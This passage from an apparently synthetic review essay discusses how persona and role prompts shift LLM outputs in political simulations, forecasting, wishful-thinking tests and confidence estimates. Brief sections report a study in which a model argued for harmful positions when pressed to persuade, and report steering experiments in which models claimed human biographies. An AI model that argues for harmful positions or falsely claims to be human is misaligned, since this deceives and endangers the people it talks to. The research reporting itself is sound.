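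A rate of 95% is suspicious because real partisans don't support their party in every post. Nudo and colleagues counted a user as Republican if their messages averaged above 0.25, with pro-Republican messages scored as 1, neutral ones as 0 and pro-Democratic ones as −1. A user with 30 pro-Republican messages and 70 neutral ones would average 0.3 and count as Republican.

Emojis and hashtags allow a clearer comparison with the real users. About 13% of human tweets contained an emoji and 4% contained a hashtag, but emojis and hashtags appeared in over 49% of Mistral's replies. When the prompt included the users' tweets, DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. This looks like the car ban from the invented example, since readers can tell immediately from a rainbow or #MAGA which side the writer is on. However,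 the models used some hostile partisan hashtags, including #oldmantrump, slightly less often than people did.

Giving the models the user's past tweets also made their replies more toxic. A standard classifier rated about 5% of the users' own replies as toxic. The models produced few toxic replies when given only the user's leaning, but with the past tweets, the Gemini models exceeded the human rate. The models weren't simply copying the users' usual tone, because most models' replies tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet among the 30 in the prompt.

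Nudo and colleagues attribute all this to training. They say it gives extra weight to slogans and other conspicuous partisan words because those words help predict the surrounding text. They didn't test this, and I would expect a training objective that rewards accurate frequencies to have the opposite effect.

A simpler possible explanation is the choice of tweets. All 30 came from a collection of posts about the election, so a user who mostly writes about baseball would look like someone who writes only about Trump and Harris. The prompt also told the model that the bio reflected the user's ideology and should guide the tone of the reply.

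### Removing parts of a persona one at a time

If certain statements in a persona cause the overshoot, then deleting them should reduce it. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tried this with personas built from the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large survey of US voters. A full persona listed the respondent's demographics, ideology, interests and main political concerns. It also contained three kinds of partisan statement:

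- lists of people and groups that the respondent loves or hates
- party identification, such as "You are a strong Democrat"
- the respondent's vote in 2020

The researchers deleted these cumulatively, in that order, and asked each persona how warmly it felt towards the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100. The party gap is the persona's rating of its own party minus its rating of the other. They also asked each persona whether members of each party were honest, selfish and so on, and whether it would follow them online. They then put 500 personas on a simulated Twitter and counted how many of the resulting connections crossed party lines. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini. Michailidis and colleagues report consistent results for three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

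| Deleted from the persona | Party gap compared with ANES | Traits and stated willingness to follow | Cross-party connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points too large | Almost total preference for own party | Almost none |
| Love/hate lists | About right | Almost unchanged | Almost none |
| Lists and party identification | Too small | Weaker preference | Republicans close to the real-world rate |
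| Lists, party identification and vote | Too small | Weaker still | Democrats close to the real-world rate |

The second row is evidence that a short label alone is not enough to make a simulated partisan too hostile. Without the lists, a persona could still state that the respondent was a strong Democrat who had voted for Biden, yet the average party gap matched the survey.

The lists already exaggerated people's survey answers. They turned any rating of 90 or above into "You love" and any rating of 10 or below into "You hate". A persona based on someone who rated the Republican Party at 10 could therefore hate Republicans, and a model that then gave a rating of 0 would be following the prompt literally. This may account for some of the 15 points.

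Party identification had a different effect. It seems to have made judgments of the other side uniform, even where it left average warmth about right. With the full persona, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. This changed only when the party label was removed. ANES has no comparable questions on these traits, so the size of the error is unknown, but it's hard to believe that real partisans would be unanimous.

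The real-world rate for connections is 21.5%, from a study of US legislators on Twitter, who are not typical users. The benchmark for stated willingness to follow comes from people who followed politicians during the 2012 election, among whom 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. With all three kinds of statement deleted, 46% of the simulated Democrats and 22% of the simulated Republicans were willing to follow someone from the other party. No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks at once, so deleting statements until one number matches its benchmark doesn't produce a realistic partisan.

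Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records a person's position on every question, including those they rarely think about, and a persona presents each position as a fact that is always relevant. They tested a related idea by adding "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest. Political polarization didn't change. Polarization over soccer increased as political statements disappeared, which fits the salience account, but it stayed far below political polarization. One sentence about soccer is a weak test of whether adding more details about a person's life would reduce the influence of their politics.

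### Partisan personas and persuasive messages

Two personas with mild labels can still respond very differently to provocative material. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models how likely they were to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The prompt described the model as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. Half of the messages used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, and the rest used none of these techniques.

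For plain tweets about the war in Ukraine, the left-leaning persona averaged 3.36 and the right-leaning one 3.43. For tweets with a persuasion technique, the left-leaning average fell to 2.41 while the right-leaning average stayed at 3.43, so the gap grew from less than 0.1 points to about 1 point. The typical user averaged 2.92 for plain tweets and about 2.10 for persuasive ones. The pattern was weaker in news articles, with a left-right gap of about 0.2 points for plain passages and 0.5 for persuasive ones.

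Antelmi and colleagues describe this as increased polarization, and relative to the typical user it is. But their comparison doesn't show that the personas were more polarized than people, because it has no human ratings of the same messages. The mix of political views may also have differed between the persuasive tweets and the plain ones. If more of the persuasive tweets expressed views that the models associate with the right, the right-leaning persona would endorse them for their content, regardless of the name-calling.

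### Long backstories and lost variation

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that short profiles are not always too extreme. It compared short demographic profiles with long life stories, which base models generated by answering open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into computer code. The simulated people then answered a Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence.

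The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's own members rate it and how the other party's members rate it. Real respondents had a gap of 1.63 in ratings of Democrats and 1.61 in ratings of Republicans. The table gives the simulated gaps in the same order. The short profile is a few sentences giving the persona's party (e.g. "You are a Republican"), age, income and similar details.

| Base model | Short profile | Interview backstory |
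|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.44 / 0.39 | 1.02 / 1.07 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.55 / 0.63 | 1.26 / 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 1.02 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.94 |

All the simulated partisans were less hostile than the real ones, so the backstories made them more realistic by increasing their hostility rather than by reducing an exaggeration.

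The short profiles did overshoot in some models on another survey, which measured how far people misjudge the other party's opinion of them and of itself. For Republicans, the gap among real people was 1.18. With question-and-answer profiles, it was 4.45 in Qwen2 and 4.50 in Qwen2.5, and backstories reduced these to 2.72 and 1.06. In Llama 3.1, question-and-answer profiles gave a gap of −0.77, so the simulated people erred in the opposite direction from real people. Whether a short profile overshoots evidently depends on the model and the question.

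The study also shows that a simulation can lose variation without becoming more extreme. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o backstories, with notes from simulated experts such as a psychologist, and asked it to predict each person's answers. GPT-4o's hostility gaps, 1.26 and 1.49, were slightly smaller than the human ones. But Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the spread of the answers, was 3.6 to 3.8 for GPT-4o and 2.2 to 2.3 for people. From these figures, the spread of GPT-4o's answers works out to about half that of the human answers. GPT-4o rarely chose the most extreme options, such as "a lot more immoral", which some real partisans do choose.

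More information about a person helped here, but 30 tweets made the simulated X users worse. The kind of information probably matters, since an interview about someone's life covers much more than politics and the election tweets contained little else. The studies also differ in their models and tasks. The backstory study mostly used base models to answer survey questions, while the X study mostly used chat models to write posts. Within the backstory experiments, longer and more consistent stories matched people better. Filtering out contradictions reduced the mismatch between simulated and human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

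### When the default is the extreme answer

A persona can also make answers less extreme. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three legal psychology experiments with current chat models, once in their default role and once as ordinary Americans with a name, age, job and personality. In one experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the clerk has lied about whether the purchase earns any. Asked how much the lie mattered to the customer, the models chose the top of the 7-point scale about 73% of the time in their default role and about 42% of the time with personas.

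In an experiment on negligence, personas made models exaggerate one effect slightly more and another less. People judged someone who skipped a safety precaution 5.0 points more harshly on a 21-point scale if 90% of others took it than if 10% did. The difference was 8.5 points for the models by default and 9.7 with personas. The cost of the precaution changed people's judgments by only 1.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant. It changed the models' judgments by 6.8 points by default and 4.4 with personas.

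Arbel concedes that the personas might work partly by adding random noise. Noise alone would reduce the number of answers at the top of the scale, because an answer of 7 can only move down. None of these personas resembled an extreme campaigner. Still, a role prompt that describes an ordinary person can give less lopsided answers than no role at all, at least when the default assistant already answers at the end of the scale.

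### Intensity words

None of these studies changes only the intensity word in a role prompt, for example from "moderate" to "strong" to "extreme". The ANES personas included strong and moderate partisans, but the researchers deleted the whole statement instead of varying the adjective in it. The X experiment gave each model a leaning on a continuous scale, which is closer to a test of intensity, but the results are averages over broad groups of Democrats, Republicans and neutral users.

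*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, comes closest to testing a change in intensity. The researchers asked models to argue for harmful positions and told them to persuade as if their lives depended on it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of these requests. When the researchers removed that instruction and a sentence describing the conversation as research, it complied 75% of the time. The change affected whether the model argued at all, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two sentences.

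A proper test would need a human benchmark for each word. That is feasible for "strong Democrat", because ANES asks people how strongly they identify with their party. It's much harder for "extreme optimist", because few people would describe themselves that way, and the people others call extreme may not agree on much. "Take the most extreme position you can" has no human benchmark, because it tells the model to advocate, not to give a typical campaigner's view.

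### Models that soften or refuse the role

Safety training can reduce the overshoot. Most of the simulated X users were fairly neutral and polite when the prompt gave only a number for their leaning, perhaps because the assistant's usual caution outweighed it. A model may also refuse to play a clearly harmful role.

How often this happens varies a lot between companies. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused to argue for clearly harmful positions. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one. These were requests for persuasion without a persona, so the rates for an extremist character could differ. Newer versions of these models have since been released.

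Refusals can skew measurements of how extreme personas are. If a model plays the milder members of a group but refuses to play the most radical ones, its answers will make the group look more moderate than it is. A model is unlikely to refuse to play a free-bus campaigner, but in a simulated population of political extremists, it could refuse to play the people a researcher wanted to study.

### Theatrical speech away from the default

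An extreme persona seems extreme partly because of its style. Lu and colleagues examined this by steering models, which means changing their internal activations directly. They computed the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of all the role-playing activations to the default assistant's activations. Then they pushed the models away from the assistant end by adding a vector at a middle layer for every token.

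They did this while the models played 50 sober roles, such as lawyer and economist. With a moderate push, the models were more likely to stop identifying as AI systems. Qwen, playing an economist, had previously named Alibaba as its developer but now claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen more often kept inventing a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience.

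This suggests why a character far from the default might sound theatrical even if the prompt doesn't ask for drama. The trait "dramatic" lies towards the same end of the axis as the unusual roles, so a prompt that moves the model towards a zealot may also make it somewhat more dramatic. Extreme opinions alone can't explain the effect, because here it appeared in lawyers and economists.

Lu and colleagues' finding doesn't explain why a simulated Republican dislikes Democrats more than real Republicans do, or why a simulated campaigner would say 90% instead of 75%. They measured who the model claimed to be and how it spoke, but a campaigner can speak theatrically and still give a sensible estimate, or give an absurd one in flat prose. Strong steering may also push activations further than any ordinary role prompt does.

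## How far estimates move from the default when a role is assigned

In the bus example, the campaigner's 90% is 50 percentage points above the default estimate of 40%. Percentage points are easy to read, but they can mislead when a probability is close to 0 or 100%. A rise from 45% to 55% rarely changes a decision. A rise from 1% to 11% covers the same 10 points but makes the event eleven times as likely. Log-odds separate the two cases. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, and the shift from default is the difference between two logits:

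$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{shift} = \text{logit}(p_{\text{role}}) - \text{logit}(p_{\text{default}}).$$

Suppose a model answers 20% by default and 70% when assigned a role. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 2.33, a factor of about 9.3, so the shift in log-odds is ln 9.3, or about 2.2. A 10-point move from 45% to 55% multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while a 10-point move from 1% to 11% multiplies them by 12.

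The multiplier can also be read as the strength of evidence that would justify the same shift. Evidence that is 9.3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would justify multiplying the odds by 9.3, but a role prompt usually contains no evidence about the claim. The multiplier is 13.5 for the bus campaigner (a shift of +2.6) and 0.64 for the cautious economist (a shift of −0.4).

The formula can't be used at exactly 0% or 100%, where the logit is infinite. A model playing an extreme character might well give those answers, so a researcher has to cap them or count them separately.

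### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce 35% once and 45% the next time. A 10-point difference between one default answer and one answer in role therefore doesn't show that the role changed the estimate. Researchers need to run each prompt many times, in separate conversations, and compare the difference between the two averages with the variation among answers to the same prompt. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't fully solve this, because a trivial rewording of the prompt might have produced a different fixed answer.

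The question must be worded identically with and without the role. A model's estimates that a policy will succeed and that it will fail often don't add up to 100%, so if the question changes along with the role, a shift in the estimate may come from the wording rather than the role.

A role prompt also adds text, and it may lead the model to write an argument before it gives a number. Comparing it with a neutral prompt of equal length, such as a paragraph about how to lay out the answer, helps to separate the character's effect from that of the added length. The two prompts should also match in whether they ask for reasoning. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the role with that of reasoning, which by itself changed many answers in the sycophancy experiments.

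### Economists who differ only in their biographies

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested roles that describe a person without giving that person a side to argue. They had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of experts, held between 2013 and 2025. Each prompt contained the bank's latest press release, current economic figures and one of 2,368 short biographies of people who study the euro area economy. The model forecast inflation, core inflation (which excludes energy, food, alcohol and tobacco), GDP growth and unemployment. For each round, the researchers also collected 100 forecasts using the same prompt without the biography.

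The biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy. Average errors with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31), while the errors ranged from about 0.1 to 1.3 points depending on the variable and the forecast horizon. Iadisernia and Camassa report this difference as positive but its test statistic as negative, so it isn't clear which version was more accurate, though this matters little when the difference is so small.

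The simulated economists also agreed with each other much more closely than real ones do. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecasts within a typical round, in percentage points.

| Variable | Current year, personas | Current year, human experts | Next year, personas | Next year, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Core inflation | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
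| GDP growth | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For most variables and horizons, at least the middle half of the personas gave exactly the same figure. Answers were required to have one decimal place, which hid any smaller disagreement. These spreads show how far the roles moved the estimates better than the accuracy result does. Average error could have stayed the same if some biographies had raised the forecasts and others had lowered them, but a standard deviation of 0.05 points means any such shifts were mostly small. The researchers compared the spread only with that of human experts, so it's unclear whether the biographies added any variation beyond what random sampling produces.

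Several features of the experiment would have kept the shift small. The prompt included a press release and current figures, which gave the model a strong starting point in every role. GPT-4o's training data also included text from the period covered by nearly all of the first 44 rounds, and a biography is less likely to change a model's forecast if the model can recall the actual inflation figures. Most importantly, Iadisernia and Camassa rejected any biography that expressed an opinion, including phrases like "optimistic about" and "skeptical of". This suited their purpose, but it removed the roles most likely to move a forecast.

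*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the equivalent American survey, found some benefit from biographies. It gave models the education, employers and job titles of the survey's actual participants, along with economic data. Leaving out the personal details increased the average error for GDP by 4 to 15%, compared with 8 to 37% for leaving out the real-time data and 53 to 757% for leaving out the human panel's previous median forecast. According to Iadisernia and Camassa, the version without biographies still used a generic forecaster prompt. If so, the American study compared a detailed role with a vague one, whereas the European study compared a role with none. In both studies, the role mattered far less than the information supplied with it.

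Professional role prompts can also contain forecasting advice. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) had models predict job postings as various professionals. The economics researcher was told to "Dampen extremes and smooth trajectories", and the AI researcher was told to discount hype that nobody had replicated. They report that persona prompts had advantages for short-term trends. But a model told to "Dampen extremes" might give a flatter forecast with or without the job title.

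### Roles that come with a wanted answer

In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested whether a model's estimate changes when its assigned character has a stake in the outcome. A football fan has a reason to hope for a win, for example, whereas an economist has no particular reason to hope that inflation will be 2.1% instead of 2.3%. They were looking for wishful thinking, the human tendency to overestimate the chances of outcomes one wants and underestimate those of outcomes one dreads.

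Each prompt described an uncertain event and stated its probability, such as 50% based on 100 simulated trials. The model had to estimate that probability, so it could answer correctly by copying the number. The events were a draw from an urn, a hurricane, a football match and a match of quidditch (the sport in the Harry Potter books). The model answered with no role, after being told to imagine being in the situation, or as a named character such as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. In the two role-play versions, the outcome ranged from highly undesirable to highly desirable for the character. A neutral version kept the character but removed the stake, which makes it a better control than a prompt with no character.

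The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 in spring 2025, with ten runs per condition. With no role, or with a neutral outcome, the estimates stayed at the stated 50%. When the role had a stake in the outcome, only Sonnet's football estimates and DeepSeek's quidditch estimates clearly moved in both directions, and only when the model played a named character.

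A second experiment tested ten models, including several trained to reason at length. It used the urn, where the models had tended to emphasize objectivity and do the arithmetic. Some prompts now also told the model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it, and one version added "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." Three models then showed the full pattern. The table lists all five clear cases, with the shift in log-odds from the stated 50% in brackets.

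| Model and event | Outcome the character wants | Outcome the character dreads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 66.5% (+0.69) | 40.0% (−0.41) |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 62.5% (+0.51) | 33.0% (−0.71) |
| Claude Opus 3, urn, with emotional instructions | 65.7% (+0.65) | 35.5% (−0.60) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, urn, with emotional instructions | 61.5% (+0.47) | 38.5% (−0.47) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, urn, with emotional instructions | 52.5% (+0.10) | 45.0% (−0.20) |

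Sonnet's odds for the same football result were about three times as high when the character wanted that result as when the character dreaded it. This is the closest comparison to an optimist versus a pessimist, although only the character's stake in the match changed. The two sports findings are the clearest of 16 combinations of model and event, so they overstate the typical effect.

Log-odds are useful here because DeepSeek's shifts at other stated probabilities varied less on that scale than in percentage points. When the character wanted the result, the estimate rose from 25% to 40%, from 50% to 62.5% and from 75% to 82.5%. The increase halved from 15 to 7.5 percentage points, while the multiplier on the odds fell only from 2.0 to 1.6. Its answers were less regular when the character dreaded the result. A stated 75% became 26%, which is close to the 25% chance of the opposite result,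 so the model may have answered about the wrong team.

Sonnet's 66.5% is wrong as a forecast because the prompt had already given the answer. It may be an accurate portrayal of a fan, but Yongsatianchot and Marsella didn't collect answers from people in the same situations, so their experiment can't show whether the simulated fans were more or less biased than real ones.

The results also suggest that a character's hopes affect a model's calculation only when the prompt encourages it. In the urn problem, giving the character a stake in the outcome did not by itself shift the estimates. The hopeful sentence had its own effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Opus 3, which gave estimates above 50% and mentioned feeling optimistic even when the character had nothing to gain from either ball.

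Instructions about the audience can also indicate which answer is wanted. In a small informal test posted online, someone asked GPT-4o for the probability that AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) will be solved before 2040. The tester told the model that its audience was either a researcher or a policy-maker and, in half of the conditions, that it was trying to reassure them. Each of the four conditions was run in eight separate conversations. Adding the aim of reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30 percentage points for both audiences, while the choice of audience made little difference.

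This test varied the audience and the aim of the answer but didn't assign the model a role. Every condition specified an audience, so the test doesn't measure a shift from the default estimate. Eight conversations per condition is a small sample, though a difference of almost 30 points is probably more than noise. The word "solved" may have contributed to the difference, since a model can justify a reassuring number by counting a modest achievement as a solution. A question with a precise criterion, such as whether bus journeys rise by a third within two years, makes this harder.

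The same person also repeated the question within a single conversation. The estimates drifted down when the aim was to reassure and up otherwise, which is a good reason to collect samples in separate conversations.

### The default is not a neutral starting point

A shift from 40% to 55% looks like a distortion if 40% is treated as the model's unbiased opinion. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, provide evidence that default estimates have distortions of their own. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits, public policy and similar subjects. For each one, they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their score, called Skew, is the amount by which they don't:

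$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100.$$

Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models with no assigned role. The models came from eight companies and included 2026 releases such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They call the 14 models with a positive average Skew optimistic, and these ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. They call the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic because their average Skew was negative. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as a 25% chance of admission, all the models repeated it and the Skew disappeared.

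Calling a positive Skew "optimistic" is misleading, because swapping the success and failure estimates leaves the score unchanged. A model that answers 60% to both questions gets a Skew of +20 although it doesn't favour either outcome. In a smaller set of runs, Gemini Pro 3.1 counts as optimistic even though it gave success an average of 48% and failure an average of 56%. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20%, when both should be 50%, gets a Skew of zero. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can check which estimates were too high.

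The benchmark does measure how much the answer depends on which outcome the question names. In the same smaller set of runs, GPT-5.4 put success at 54% on average when asked about success. When asked about failure, it answered 55.5%, which implies a 44.5% chance of success. The model therefore has two default estimates nearly 10 points apart, so a role that moves the answer by 5 points has a smaller effect than the choice of question.

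Cho and Koshiyama checked whether the pattern depended on how they set up the questions. Making the general instructions shorter or longer didn't change the sign of the Skew in any of six comparisons. Changing the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" didn't change the sign either, and it moved the results by less than 2 points in the two models they tested. They conclude that the models weren't being sycophantic. If the 2 points refer to the Skew, that conclusion doesn't follow, because a sycophantic model would raise its estimates for success and lower its estimates for failure, and the two changes would cancel out.

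When the prompt warned that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, GPT-5.4's average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. A sentence of favourable or unfavourable information about the scenario, such as whether a founder had experience, made a larger total difference, about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Some of that movement is reasonable, because a founder's experience is evidence about whether a business will succeed. A role prompt that includes such details could move the estimate for the same reason.

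Post-training had a large effect on the Skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions. The chat version had a higher Skew in all four Llama pairs and a lower Skew in all five Qwen pairs. For example, the Skew rose from −3.1 to +12.2 in Llama 3.1 70B and fell from +16.1 to −0.1 in Qwen3 14B. The Llama figures are less certain because the two larger base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time. These differences resemble the shift that a role produces, if the default assistant is treated as a role.

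*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared predictions for all 104 matches of the tournament from four agents based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without varying their role. All four were underconfident, since the team they thought most likely to win won more often than they had estimated. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. Favourites also did better in this tournament than the betting odds implied, so some of the apparent underconfidence may be luck. But if a model's default estimates are underconfident, a role that pushes them away from 50% could improve them.

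### Superforecaster prompts on resolved questions

Prompts often assign a model the role of a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this role on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. In the first study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered the questions with 38 prompts. The control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format.

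The table shows a selection. The middle column is the forecasts' average distance from 50%, in percentage points. The last column is the estimated change in Brier score relative to the control, and negative numbers mean better forecasts.

| Prompt | Distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | – |
| Short superforecaster persona | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 | −0.011 |
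| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | 17.5 | +0.033 |

The superforecaster persona did not change accuracy, but it moved forecasts almost 4 percentage points further from 50% on average. The upward and downward shifts cancelled out, leaving the average forecast at 45.3% with and without the persona, so the average shift alone would not show this effect.

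Forecasts can move without changing the Brier score if they go from slightly too cautious to slightly too bold. Suppose a model gives 63% to a group of claims, 65% of which turn out to be true. If a role raises the estimate to 67%, the error goes from 2 points too low to 2 points too high, and the expected Brier score stays the same. Something like this may have happened with the superforecaster persona, though an average over 100 varied questions can hide other patterns.

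It is also doubtful that the persona itself caused the movement, because asking for step-by-step reasoning without a role moved forecasts just as far from 50%. The persona may have led the models to think more before answering, which any prompt could do. Forecasts further from 50% weren't reliably more or less accurate. The propose-and-select prompt moved forecasts about as far as step-by-step reasoning did and made them significantly less accurate. The only other prompt that differed significantly from the control in the main analysis was the Bayesian one, which also made forecasts less accurate.

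A second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and used a longer superforecaster persona from earlier research. The change in the Brier score was −0.002, again indistinguishable from zero. The questions may have left little room for improvement. Some, for example, were about whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, which is hard to predict even for an expert.

Many superforecaster prompts do more than assign a role. The one in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also explains the Brier score, tells the model to minimize it, supplies news articles and asks it to work step by step. If such a prompt beats a bare question, the news articles are a more likely reason than the job title. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, used an automated search to improve its prompts, but its control prompt already described the model as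 a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. The gains Metaculus found for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano therefore don't show what that role contributed. DeepSeek-R1 didn't improve. Metaculus scored the forecasts against its human community's forecasts, not against outcomes, which would penalize a model for being right when the community was wrong.

Each of these prompts is a request for accuracy, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. I found no test of a superforecaster role on the 2026 models, and none that gave a model optimist and pessimist roles and scored its estimates in both against outcomes.

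### The missing test of "be extreme"

We found no study that scores forecasts made under a "be extreme" instruction against actual outcomes. None of the 38 prompts in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study asks for an extreme position. Experiments that assign a character who wants a particular answer come closer, but their prompts included the right answer, and the characters were only hopeful or worried. Any claim that "take the most extreme position you can" worsens a model's forecasts by a known amount is therefore an extrapolation.

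The instruction could change an estimate in at least two ways. A model arguing for free buses might move every estimate towards the answer that favours them. A model with no side to argue might instead move each estimate further from 50%, turning 60% into 90% and 40% into 10%. The average signed shift would show the first effect but could completely miss the second, as it would have with the superforecaster persona. A test therefore also needs to report the average distance from 50%.

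A suitable experiment would use several hundred resolved questions whose answers the model couldn't have seen. The model would answer each question with no role, with a neutral paragraph, as a campaigner for the outcome, and as a campaigner against it. It would answer in each campaigner role with and without the words "be extreme", to separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the assigned side. The same data would show whether the average of the two campaigners' estimates is useful.

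There is a way to predict the damage if the default estimates are calibrated. When an event has a true probability q and a model says p, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

If free buses have a 40% chance of raising ridership by a third, the default answer of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. The extreme campaigner's answer of 90% adds a penalty of 0.5², or 0.25, for a total of 0.49. This is about twice as bad as the default and much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A milder campaigner's answer of 55% adds only 0.0225. The penalty is the square of the answer's distance from the true probability, so an intensity word that doubles the distance would quadruple the penalty.

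## What roles do to stated confidence and to accuracy

Researchers can score a forecast only after the event, so most work on roles and calibration uses exam questions, whose answers are already known. A role can worsen a model's calibration in two ways. It can raise the model's stated confidence without changing any answers, as when confidence in the ten example claims rose from 70% to 95%. It can also lower the model's accuracy while its stated confidence stays the same. For example, if a model states 80% confidence and a role lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60%, the model is now overconfident by 20 points. A user who knew about either problem could discount the stated confidence, but in the second case the answers would still be worse.

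### Confidence that follows the stereotype

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three models from early 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) for the first problem. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the hardest came from GPQA, a multiple-choice set written by people who hold or are studying for doctorates. Each model received ten questions at a time. One prompt told it to answer them as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, and a separate prompt asked how many of the ten that character would get right.

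The models answered about equally well in every role, but their confidence estimates followed the stereotype of each role. All three overrated the expert and underrated the layperson. Llama and GPT-4o also underrated the randomly chosen person, while Claude's estimate was roughly right.

Xu and colleagues measured this with an overplacement score. In psychology, overplacement usually means overrating oneself compared with other people. Their version reverses the comparison, so a positive score means that the model overrates the character more than it overrates itself. With C for the estimated share of correct answers and A for the actual share,

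$$\text{overplacement} = (C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}}).$$

For example, suppose a model with no role predicts that it will get 7 out of 10 and gets 6, an overestimate of 10 points. It predicts that an expert would get 9, but still gets 6 when it answers as an expert. That is an overestimate of 30 points, so the score is 30 − 10 = +20. If it predicts that a layperson would get 3 and again gets 6, the score is −30 − 10 = −40. When accuracy doesn't change, the two A terms cancel and the score is the difference between the two estimates.

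The wording of the prompts makes these scores hard to interpret. For the expert and the layperson, the confidence prompt described a third person called A and asked how many questions A could answer, so the model was predicting someone else's result. A layperson would get about 2.5 out of 10 by guessing on four-option questions, so an estimate of 3 for graduate-level physics is sensible. It counts as underconfidence only because the formula compares it with the model's own accuracy, which stayed high because the model didn't imitate the layperson's ignorance. This experiment doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expert personas easily inflate a model's confidence.

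The paper's demographic prompts are a better test, because they gave the model a race, gender and age group and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Accuracy again hardly changed. Llama and Claude stated lower confidence as women than as men or nonbinary people, and lower confidence as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people between those ages. GPT-4o's stated confidence varied little between groups. The results for race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists them among the underconfident ones.

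So the first problem occurs in two of the three models. A sentence about the speaker's age or gender changed the model's stated confidence in its chemistry knowledge, although it has no bearing on what the model knows.

### Asking for confidence apart from the answer

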